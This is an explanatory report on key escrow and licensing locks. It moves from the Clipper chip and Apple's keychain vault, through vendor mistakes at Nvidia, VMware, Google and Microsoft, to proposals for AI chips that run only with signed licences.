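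NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that Blaze's finding did not expose anyone's messages and that the method was too slow for phone calls. The designers had known and accepted that users could defeat the access field with enough time and effort. Denning and Smid added that production cards could count faulty fields and pause or lock after too many. This might have blocked honest users too, since a bad connection can also damage a field.

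NIST also argued that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably use another encryption product. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but it weakened the case for the programme, because it meant that escrow would mainly help catch criminals who hadn't thought about wiretaps.

A licence for an AI chip can avoid this weakness by using a digital signature, which lets the chip check the whole licence without having anyone's secret key.

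### Why the programme failed

Nearly all of the 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals who commented on the proposed standard opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments, so they were not a random sample of public opinion. Fifteen of the industry organisations objected to the secret cipher, and 19 said that the government had not explained how the escrow would work. On NIST's recommendation, the Secretary of Commerce still approved the standard, and NIST stressed that using it was voluntary. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

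Few people volunteered to use the Clipper chip. A government briefing that the privacy group EPIC (1993) made public proposed buying 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $9 million. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 devices in four models, two of which had no Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The model with only the Clipper chip went mainly to government customers. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* on Flickr.

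Blaze thinks the programme would have failed even with a sound access field. Software could by then encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. The growing database of keys would also have been a very attractive target. The government's main leverage was its control over exports, which it used to make escrowed products easier to sell abroad than other strong encryption. It gave up that leverage when it relaxed the export rules at the end of the decade, under pressure from industry and with some US allies resisting escrow.

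### How Apple recovers a keychain

Someone who loses their iPhone may need to recover the passwords saved on it. Apple keeps an encrypted escrow record for this purpose, guarded by hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that use keys without releasing them. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes the process:

1. The user signs in with their account password and answers a text message sent to their registered phone number.
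2. The user enters their iCloud security code. The device proves to a cluster of modules that the code is correct without sending the code to Apple.
3. Each module checks separately that the user has not made too many attempts.
4. If a majority of the modules agree, the cluster decrypts the record and sends it to the user's device, which uses it to unlock the passwords.

After several wrong codes, the user has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth wrong code, the cluster destroys the record. If the code had six random digits, a thief who got as far as entering it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it within ten attempts. A TPM also limits guesses, but its count of failures falls over time, so a patient thief can keep trying.

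Lawfare, a website on national security law, identified two ways around the limit. An attacker could obtain the modules' master key and then try codes elsewhere, or install new code that resets the counter. To prevent this, Apple destroys the access cards that would let anyone change the modules' code. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told a conference in 2016 that three groups within Apple kept the cards in separate safes until the modules went into service. MacSurfer reported that staff then put the cards through a blender. If anyone tampers with the modules, the cluster deletes its private key.

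These measures also limit the harm Apple's staff can do. Criminals who deceived Apple Store employees could get an activation lock removed, but deceiving Apple Support about a keychain would get them only whatever remained of the ten guesses allowed. Microsoft could give the FBI BitLocker recovery keys because it could read them, whereas Apple would need the user's code to open a keychain record.

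### What Apple's design gives up

A user who enters ten wrong codes loses the escrow record permanently. Unless another of their devices still has the passwords, they have to reset every account by hand. Proof of identity doesn't help, because nobody at Apple can override the modules. An intruder who got past the account password and text message check could also destroy the record on purpose by entering wrong codes.

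Apple can't repair a fault in modules that are already in service either. It has to set up a new cluster of modules and send out a software update that connects users' devices to it. Tampering with a cluster would destroy every record it protects, but Apple would then notify the affected users, who could enrol again. Most of them would presumably still have their passwords on a working device.

Outsiders have to take Apple's word that it destroyed every card. Apple can also move users to new modules, so destroying the old cards doesn't stop it from building a weaker system later, by choice or under a government's orders.

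### The argument over lawful access

By 2015, senior officials were again asking companies to give investigators access to encrypted data. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" governed by court orders and clear rules. He said companies should design it in from the start instead of improvising when investigators arrived.

Fifteen security experts, including Blaze, argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) that guaranteed access for investigators would create serious risks for everyone. Many services now delete each session key after use so that an intruder who steals a key later cannot read old messages, but guaranteed access would require some key that still opens them. It would also add complicated features to products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and anyone who stole the investigators' keys would get the same access as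 the investigators. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the experts thought the demand for quick access made this impractical. It was also unclear which governments should have access to a product sold around the world.

Their most worrying example came from Greece, where intruders used a wiretapping feature in Vodafone's equipment to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Vodafone had not bought the feature, which arrived in an upgrade, and lacked the tools to audit its use. The case involved no escrowed keys, so it is only indirect evidence about escrow, but it shows that outsiders can use a feature built for lawful access to spy on the government it was meant to serve.

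Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) warned in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* that key recovery depends on highly sensitive keys that must always be available, and they doubted that anyone could run it securely on a large scale. Apple now runs a service of roughly this kind for its own customers, which gave defenders of lawful access their best reply. They might argue that if Apple can protect its customers' passwords, it could also protect a key for the police.

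Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, relays the experts' answer that Apple would have to replace the modules to turn the vault into an access system. The current modules are secure partly because nobody can open a record without the user's code. Modules built for the police would have to open records without that code, and so would have to distinguish genuine requests from false ones. The 2015 paper had asked how a company could do this for thousands of police agencies around the world. Apple's vault weakens the claim that nobody can store so many sensitive keys safely, but it does not show how to check police requests. *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016) argues that Apple was already taking a serious risk by keeping backup copies of keys, though it had sound business reasons for doing so.

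Defenders can also reply that the experts considered only the drawbacks. The 1998 report deliberately did not consider whether key recovery would help the police, and a legislature might accept some extra risk to solve a larger number of serious crimes. Blaze doubted that the police needed the help. In the latest annual figures he had in 2011, US investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. But those figures predate the spread of strong default encryption on phones and in messaging apps, so they are weak evidence about the problem Comey described.

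### Keys that read and keys that enable

An authoriser's key would sign licences for AI chips instead of decrypting messages. The experts' 1998 report treats signing keys separately because nobody needs to recover a lost one; others can revoke it and accept a new key. Similarly, an AI chip's owner who loses a licence needs only a new licence, so no third party has to store the owner's secrets, and the objection about old messages doesn't apply. A thief with the authoriser's key could unlock chips but couldn't read the data on them, unless the same key also approved firmware.

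The objection about attractive targets applies in full, because one stolen key could license every chip that trusts it. Revoking the key would work only on chips that learn of the change, which a smuggler would prevent. Insiders could also misuse the key. Foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust a lock controlled by the US government, as some allies distrusted escrow. But they would have fewer alternatives than the phone buyers who ignored Clipper, because few companies make advanced AI chips.

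Unlocking an AI chip doesn't have to be secret, or instant unless a fault has stopped a whole cluster at once. The authoriser could therefore keep its key offline or require several holders to approve each use, safeguards the experts thought impractical for police access.

Openness would also help expose some abuses. The 1998 report calls the key owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse, and secret access removes that defence. The owner of an AI chip would notice a wrongful shutdown immediately and complain, but would benefit from a wrongful unlock and have no reason to report it, so someone else would have to check the record of unlocks.

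Apple's practice of destroying escrow records and the means of changing its own rules would be much harder to copy for AI chips. An escrow record is a backup, and a user who loses it still has a working phone. If an AI chip destroyed the only key it needs to run after ten failed attempts, a clerical error could ruin an expensive machine. An authoriser that destroyed its own means of changing the rules would stop a later government from abusing them, but nobody could then correct a bad rule without replacing chips in other people's data centres. Apple would only have to replace a few clusters of modules in its own buildings.

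## Vendor releases and expired certificates that opened or closed the wrong machines

Most companies keep the power to update products they have sold. This lets them repair a faulty lock, but it also means one mistake can reach every customer. Apple gave up that power over its keychain vaults once they were in service. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally removed a restriction on its graphics cards. Mistakes by VMware in 2008 and Google in 2025 instead left customers unable to use working products after a certain date. Microsoft and PC manufacturers spent years preparing for certificates that expired in 2026, yet some computers still could not accept the replacements.

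### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by having computers calculate enormous numbers of hashes. Graphics chips are good at this, and by early 2021 Ethereum miners were competing with gamers for Nvidia's new cards. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the GeForce RTX 3060 would mine at half speed, to help get the cards to gamers. The restriction became known as Lite Hash Rate. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for professional miners at the same time, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

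The limit worked through the driver, the software that a computer uses to control its graphics card. When the driver detected Ethereum mining, it slowed the card. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* suggested that detecting the mining would be easy, but that a driver was a weak place to enforce the limit because a single altered driver could remove it from every RTX 3060. Nvidia replied that users could not remove the limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

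Nvidia itself then removed the limit in March 2021, when it gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that cards with this driver mined at full speed. Notebookcheck put the full speed at 45 to 50 million hashes a second, compared with 25 million under the limit. An Nvidia spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia took the driver off its website, but copies remained easy to download elsewhere.

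The handshake didn't block the driver because the driver was genuine, so nobody needed to steal a signing key. Checks of this kind can reject a driver that an outsider has altered, but they can't detect that the manufacturer released one by mistake.

At the end of April, Nvidia released a new driver and changed the cards it had yet to ship. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that cards shipping from mid-May would accept only that driver or a newer one. This was a form of rollback protection, but it did not cover cards Nvidia had already sold, which still accepted the test driver. Even if Nvidia had offered the same protection for older cards, their owners would have had to install it, and miners had no reason to.

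A lock on AI chips would have the same problem. If an authoriser signed a permissive release by mistake, it could withdraw the download and sign a better version. But a smuggler would keep the old one unless something forced an update, such as an expiring permission to run.

### Recognising a forbidden workload

Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target because miners repeated one published calculation billions of times. Training a large AI model is much harder to define because it uses the same kinds of arithmetic as training a small model or running a finished one, and developers keep changing their methods. A chip that tried to slow only the forbidden training would probably miss some of it and slow some permitted work. The authoriser would then need a way to exempt honest users, who would have to explain what they were computing.

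Criminals also tried to have the limit removed through extortion. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it. One of the group's demands was that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its cards, which the company could do with an official update that every card would accept. An attacker with enough leverage over the people who control a signing key may not need to steal it, though theft is what lock designers usually worry about.

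Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limit with no purpose, and the cards outlasted the shortage that had prompted it. AI chips could likewise outlast the reason for their restrictions if a government relaxed an export rule while chips sold under the old rule were still running. Someone would still need to be able to sign the release to unlock them.

### An expiry date left in VMware's software

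An expiry date might have limited the damage from Nvidia's test driver by disabling it after a few weeks. Software companies often put such dates in test releases for this reason, as Icrontic's *VMWare ESX 3.5U2 chaos* (2008) explains. VMware did so in 2008 but left the date in the public release.

In late July 2008, VMware released Update 2 for ESX and ESXi, programs that let one physical server run many virtual machines. When a server's clock reached midnight at the start of 12 August, the updated software treated the customer's valid licence as expired. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes a letter from VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, explaining the fault. Businesses in Asia appear to have met the problem first, because 12 August began there first.

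According to Datamation, customers could not start new virtual machines, restart ones they had shut down, or move them between servers. Machines that were already running seem to have been unaffected. A security bulletin circulated by AusCERT (2008), an Australian computer emergency team, describes failures only when customers tried to start or move a machine, and an eWeek report noted that running machines were fine. A later eWeek article, *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*, reported that running machines shut down as well, but this seems to be a mistake.

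This made the fault less harmful than it could have been. A company that left its machines running on 12 August might not have noticed anything, but one that had shut machines down for maintenance could not start them again. If a lock on an AI chip also checked for permission only at start-up, a fault in the check would not interrupt work already in progress. But a justified refusal would not interrupt that work either, and an owner under suspicion could avoid the check by never restarting.

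VMware issued a temporary patch within about a day and a full repair on 14 August, two days after the failure, according to eWeek's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems*. Nobody outside the company seems to have known how many customers the failure affected. VMware advertised more than 120,000 customers, but the fault affected only those who had installed Update 2 or a recent related patch. Update 2 had been out for about two weeks, so the customers affected were those who had updated promptly.

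Some customers set their servers' clocks back instead of waiting for the patch. VMware warned that a wrong date could disrupt databases and email, but the workaround at least gave administrators a choice in an emergency. It worked because the check relied on a clock that the customer controlled. A lock meant to restrain the owner could not rely on that clock, so an honest owner locked out by the same mistake would have to wait for whoever held the signing key.

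By September, VMware had removed expiry code from all maintenance releases of its products for large companies. It lost little by doing so because the code served only to retire test copies. An authoriser that relied on expiry to control AI chips could not remove the expiry code without giving up that control, and would have to get every date right.

### Chromecasts that apps no longer trusted

Google's Chromecast is a small device that plays video or music sent from a phone. Before an app sends anything, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement about who holds a key, to confirm that Google made the device. The check also depends on an intermediate certificate, which links the device's own certificate to Google. Certificates normally have an expiry date. The intermediate certificate for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired on 9 March 2025, according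 to TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning*. Lon.TV's *2nd Generation Chromecast DRM Certs Expired* reports that it had been set to last ten years.

Apps stopped accepting the Chromecasts' proof of identity after a certificate expired, although nothing in the devices had broken. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) reports that the lapse affected every device of both models, but does not give a number.

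Owners saw a message saying that their device was untrusted, possibly because of outdated firmware. Cluley (2025) observed in *Chromecast chaos* that a typical owner would respond with a factory reset. Google told people not to do this, but some already had.

Google announced a fix on 13 March, four days after the failure, and new firmware was reaching devices the next day, according to 9to5Google's *Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can't Cast in 'Untrusted' outage* (2025). The firmware moved the devices to a new certificate authority. CyberInsider noted that a Chromecast had to be online to receive it. A Chromecast that still had its owner's settings could download the firmware without an app. One that had been reset had to go through setup again, which Google's setup app would not complete. The reset had presumably erased the Wi-Fi details too, so the device could not get online to download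 the firmware.

Google solved this by updating its Home app instead of the device. On 20 March, Google (2025) announced that the update would reach all users that day and let them set up devices they had reset. Owners who had reset their devices had waited eleven days, about a week longer than the first owners to get the firmware.

As in the CrowdStrike outage, recovery relied on the thing that had failed. Google was able to fix the problem because it controlled both the device and the app that checked it. An authoriser might control the service that checks AI chips, but it could not use this remedy if the check happened inside the chip.

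### Replacing the keys that computers trust at start-up

Google's certificate lapsed without any public warning. Microsoft announced well in advance that three of its own would expire in 2026. They date from 2011, and Secure Boot on Windows PCs relies on them. Microsoft (2025) lists their dates and purposes:

| Certificate | Expired in 2026 | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Changes to the lists of trusted and banned start-up software |
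| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Other companies' start-up programs and the firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | The Windows boot manager |

Replacing them was complicated because no single company controls everything a PC trusts. The firmware arranges its keys in levels:

1. The platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, sits at the top and controls changes to the level below.
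2. Key enrolment keys come next. Microsoft has one, and manufacturers may have their own. Anyone with one of these keys can change the two lists at the bottom.
3. One list names the certificates and programs that the firmware accepts, and the other names those it must refuse.

Microsoft could therefore use its old enrolment key to add new certificates to the list of accepted software. But it needed the manufacturer's authorisation to replace the enrolment key itself, so it could not complete the change alone. The same division protects owners, because malware that gets into Windows cannot rewrite what the computer trusts.

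Manufacturers began putting the replacement certificates, issued in 2023, into new PCs in 2024, and almost all PCs shipped in 2025 had them, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). Microsoft began sending the certificates to existing PCs through Windows Update in January 2026. It started with machines whose diagnostic data suggested they were ready and added more each month. Some PCs first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. A PC also had to trust the new certificate before it could start a boot manager signed under it.

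Microsoft's old UEFI certificate covered both other companies' start-up programs and the firmware on add-in cards. Microsoft has replaced it with two certificates, one for each, so an owner who needs a particular graphics card to work at start-up no longer has to trust every start-up program that Microsoft has signed for other companies.

### What happened on the expiry dates

PCs without the new certificates still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but they can no longer receive new protections for the early part of start-up, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). These protections include updates to the list of banned software, so a PC with expired certificates may go on accepting an old start-up program even after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se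 resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) confirmed in late October that all the 2011 certificates had expired and that PCs without replacements still started.

The expiry therefore failed open, unlike VMware's and Google's. This is the better choice for an ordinary PC, since the owner loses some protection but keeps a working machine and has time to fix the problem. In a lock meant to restrain the owner, it would be a weakness, because a smuggler would benefit from AI chips that kept running but could no longer receive the authoriser's firmware bans.

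### What went wrong with the replacement

Preparing for the new certificates caused the worst trouble. In April 2026 HP released firmware for its business computers that sent some of them to the BitLocker recovery screen. According to the HP advisory described in Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026), entering the correct key started Windows, but the screen could return at the next restart, and the new certificates might not install. The advisory covered business laptops, desktops and workstations running recent versions of Windows 11. HP published a workaround that involved changing firmware settings by hand, and later released corrected firmware.

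Some owners could not start their machines at all. TechSpot described a ZBook workstation that froze during start-up after a firmware update. Windows Update had marked such updates as critical and installed them automatically, so most users had little chance to postpone them. It is unclear whether the freeze had the same cause as the recovery screens. Windows Latest suggested that the two were connected, but HP's advisory covered only the recovery problem.

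HP's corrected firmware did not help everyone. Microsoft and a dozen manufacturers answered administrators' questions online on 15 July, after two of the three certificates had expired. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes an administrator responsible for more than 7,000 HP laptops who still got recovery screens when testing the latest firmware. Going back to the previous version fixed his test machine, but he could hardly do that across the whole company. Strict rollback protection would have prevented that fix even on one machine. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new entries in the list of trusted software but not the new enrolment key. Neither administrator got a confirmed solution during the session.

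These reports come from people who sought help, so they are weak evidence of how common the faults were. The most useful figure came from an administrator who told Microsoft (2026) that about 30 of roughly 2,800 PCs, or around 1%, had required a recovery key after the update. His company had stored every key, but the interruptions slowed a three-person team that looked after about 3,700 machines. Microsoft replied that the update should not normally cause this and pointed to faulty firmware or altered settings, which it could not see or control.

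Some virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V system also could not replace their enrolment key because the virtual firmware blocked the change, according to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026). Both the virtual machine and the server running it needed an update, so a customer renting the virtual machine would have depended on the server's operator to update the server. Microsoft fixed this fault in March and April, but in July it still had no fix for a similar one on some machines in its Azure cloud.

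When Microsoft identified a bad combination of hardware and firmware, it could pause the update for those PCs because they still worked without the new certificates. If the expiry had stopped them from starting, Microsoft would have had to either install an update it knew was faulty or let the machines fail on a fixed date.

### Computers that could not take the new certificates

Microsoft (2026) told owners in June that some PCs could not receive the automatic update because of limits in their hardware or firmware. In some cases the manufacturer no longer supported the model or could no longer supply the firmware it needed. Microsoft advised these owners to contact the manufacturer and did not publish how many PCs it had blocked.

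Arden White of Microsoft (2026) explained that even a PC its manufacturer no longer supported could be updated if its firmware was able to accept the certificates. Some HP models from 2018 apparently had too little firmware storage. An administrator quoted by Windows Latest complained that HP had first listed these models as supported and then removed them. HP did not answer him during the July session.

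Other PCs had capable hardware but ran an unsupported version of Windows. Microsoft sends the certificates only to versions it still supports, which excludes Windows 10 unless the owner has enrolled in its extended security updates programme. These owners can usually solve the problem by enrolling or, if their PC meets the requirements, by moving to Windows 11. The owner of a PC with too little firmware storage may have to replace the main board or the whole machine.

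An AI chip could run into the same limit if its designers left no storage for future keys. The authoriser would have to either keep trusting an old key on that model or stop every chip of that model. Spare storage is cheap to include at the factory but may be impossible to add later.

More certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). PCs use them to confirm that they are connected to genuine Windows Update servers. Most devices will get the replacements through monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need action from an administrator. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that PCs that miss the change could stop receiving security fixes. Their owners would presumably have to install the new certificates some other way, because the PCs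 would no longer trust the servers that normally deliver them.

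## Licences that an AI chip needs in order to run

Under some proposals, an AI chip would run only while it had a current licence, and an authoriser could stop it by not issuing another. CNAS compares these operating licences to the product licences that unlock commercial software. A government could let one lapse if the owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a legally required check on its use. Expiry can also stop machines unintentionally, as in 2008, when VMware's servers failed because someone forgot to remove an expiry date.

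Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of a chip, through a scheme called On Demand that O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent. An Intel customer without a licence lacks only those functions, whereas the owner of an unlicensed AI chip could lose the use of the whole chip.

CNAS argues that operating licences don't need secret monitoring or insecure back doors. That is fair about the design, since the owner would know about the lock. But CNAS also notes that governments could require the mechanisms now and start using them later, so a buyer might know that a chip had a lock but not which rules it would eventually enforce.

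### A licence delivered through firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version called offline licensing. Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, wanted a system that manufacturers could deliver within a year as a firmware update, even to chips they had already sold. Those chips would need firmware verification, rollback protection and memory that an attacker cannot easily change. He infers from Nvidia's documentation that its H100 chip has all three.

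Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three fields:

- the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that it allows
- the device ID of the one chip it is for
- a licence ID, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used

After secure boot, the chip would go through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks that the device ID is its own, the licence ID is new, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
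2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it gets a valid one.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. Assuming a clock speed of 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, it would last:

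10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

A chip running continuously for five years would need about 315 of these licences. Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because he only wanted to turn the whole chip on or off, but regulators could meter energy use or memory traffic instead. He expects his on/off control to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, since the chip doesn't have to recognise what it is computing.

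### What a restart costs the owner

Any allowance left on the meter disappears when the chip loses power. The chip has already recorded the licence as used, so the owner cannot load it again. If power cuts come at random times, each one wastes half a licence on average, or about 2.9 days of use. To keep the allowance through a power cut, the chip would need rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter. Otherwise, the owner could copy a full allowance and restore the copy whenever the meter ran low.

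An owner with spare licences in the chip's memory can restart it immediately, but could also keep running it after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Ten spares would last 58 days. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. This would limit the stockpile, but the regulator would still have to decide how many spares to allow. Each extra spare protects honest owners against delays, but also lets other owners run their chips for longer if the regulator stops issuing licences in an emergency.

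The record of used licences could cause a more serious lockout. The safest place to store it is in fuses, but Petrie warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to run for five years. Restarts use up fuses too, so an honest owner with an unreliable electricity supply could lose the use of a working chip. If the chip lost power once a day, it would use all 100 fuses in just over three months, and could then presumably never accept another licence.

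In Petrie's alternative, the chip would send the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts. An old reply would not match the new data, so the chip would need no record of past licences. But the owner would depend on the regulator for a reply after every restart.

### The case against relying on firmware

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, reviewed CNAS's proposal and a similar one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He compared them to the copy protection on films and games, and argued that a lock would have to be nearly perfect to stay useful for long. A government could buy many chips and study them until it found a flaw. If the flaw was in firmware that every chip shared, finding it once would be enough to unlock them all. Rohlf therefore wanted the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

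He also doubted that manufacturers could easily patch chips in an adversary's hands. If licences expire, a regulator could withhold the next one until the owner installs the patch, which works for many faults. It doesn't work if the fault lets an owner skip the licence check, because that owner no longer needs licences. Withholding them then stops only honest owners who are slow to update.

Rohlf's other objection was that buyers would choose chips without the lock if any were powerful enough. He pointed to China's plans for at least 18 new semiconductor projects in 2024. No recovery design can prevent this, and it makes lockouts harder to justify, since honest owners would suffer from the lockouts while the intended targets bought other chips.

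CNAS thought existing security features were too weak to stop determined attackers. It proposed starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding tamper-evident features and inspections, and later stronger physical protection. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security. A gradual rollout would also limit the number of honest owners affected by early mistakes.

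### Thousands of locks in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as directing data left or right. If any of these jobs fails, the chip produces wrong results, so an attacker would have to get past the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This design comes much closer to meeting Rohlf's requirement, because altering one chip does not help unlock another. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

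Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit challenge, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that challenge.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the circuits it controls.

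A licence requirement acts as a dead-man's switch, like the control that stops a train if the driver lets go. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet and shields it from radio signals, it can't get its next licence. Leaving chips running and sending an "off" signal when necessary might seem less disruptive, but the owner could block that signal in the same way, and an authoriser may not know where a smuggled chip is.

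Fresh challenges prevent owners from storing licences for later. The allowance returns to zero at power-off, which inconveniences honest owners but also means that a thief who unplugs a chip gets one that won't run. The reset isn't a complete defence because the allowance falls with use, not time, so an owner could build up a reserve by leaving a chip powered but idle.

A dead-man's switch stops a chip if its next licence doesn't arrive, whatever the reason. An owner whose licence is late may not know whether the authoriser has refused it, lost its connection or come under attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much power over chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. Petrie (2024) suggested that manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve bad requests to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. But a regulator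 can have improper motives too, and could shut down a company just by delaying its licences. Owners would need a deadline for decisions and a reason for each refusal.

### Signing 23,000 licences a second

To show that a challenge is very unlikely to repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The same figures give the authoriser's workload:

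1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 billion licences a day

2 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licences a second

Over five years this comes to 3.65 trillion licences. Petrie's paper gives a total about ten times higher, apparently by mistake, but a repeated challenge would be extremely unlikely either way.

People cannot review this many licences one at a time, although computers can sign them. The authoriser also could not keep its signing key offline, because the machines that answer requests would need it at all times. Officials could still approve a list of chips or owners, and the machines would automatically sign licences for those on the list. An intruder who changed the list could then obtain genuine licences without stealing the key.

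The workload would rise sharply after an accident. If a data centre with 100,000 chips lost power, it would need 100 million licences before it could fully restart. At the normal rate, signing them would take 72 minutes, during which no other chip could renew. If a bad update restarted all one million chips, the backlog would take 12 hours to clear. An authoriser would need a lot of spare capacity to avoid these delays, and each extra machine holding the key would give thieves another target.

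Signing all of a chip's challenges together as a single message would cut the normal rate to about 23 signatures a second, but each block would need more circuitry to find its own challenge in the list. The questions that O'Gara and colleagues leave open include how to run licensing across hundreds of thousands of chips and how much use each licence should allow.

### If the authoriser loses its keys

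If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, nobody could issue another licence. Chips would stop as their allowances ran out, and they could not switch to a new signer because their public keys are part of the silicon. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security, and hardware security modules like those that guard Apple's keychain records.

Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but increase the risk of theft. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 0.1% chance of theft each year, and that these events are independent. Keeping four copies instead of one reduces the chance of losing the key from 1% to 1 in 100 million, but raises the chance that a thief gets a copy from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Encrypting the copies makes a stolen one less useful, but the authoriser must then protect the decryption key as well. The real chance of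 losing every copy is also higher than this calculation suggests, because an enemy trying to disable a country's AI chips would attack all the sites together.

Anyone who stole the signing key could produce unlimited licences. Petrie's main remedy is to require signatures from several independent parties, such as two-thirds of the approved regulators. A thief would then need more than one key, but every chip would stop if too many signers were unavailable or refused to cooperate. The parties would also have to automate their signing to keep up. If they all relied on the same list of approved chips, one false entry could deceive them all.

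Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. He aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so a million chips would need more than 100 keys to ensure that one stolen key couldn't authorise that many. The authoriser would have to back up and guard every key, and losing one would disable almost 10,000 chips. If it kept the keys in the same vault, a thief might take them all. Separate keys would also complicate manufacturing. The key is part of the pattern from which a factory makes the chips, so each batch would presumably need a different pattern. Writing the key into each chip afterwards would be easier, but Petrie avoids this because someone could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

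His earlier firmware design makes it easier to recover from a lost or stolen regulator's key. The manufacturer could send out an update with a new public key for the regulator, so honest owners could get working licences again if the old key was lost. After a theft, the update would also stop the thief's licences from working on any chip that installed it, though a smuggler would refuse to install it. But the power to replace the regulator's key also lets the manufacturer, or anyone who steals its firmware key, remove the lock. The 2025 design takes that power away from the manufacturer, which also removes this way of recovering from a lost or stolen key.

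### Getting licences to a disconnected data centre

If the connection to the authoriser fails, honest owners need time to restore it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a fallback. But a longer allowance also benefits an owner whom the authoriser wants to stop. With a week's allowance, 10,000 chips could do 70,000 chip-days of work after the authoriser cut them off. A long allowance doesn't help after a power cut, because the blocks restart with an allowance of zero. A storm that brought down both the power and the network would leave the data centre idle until someone reached the authoriser.

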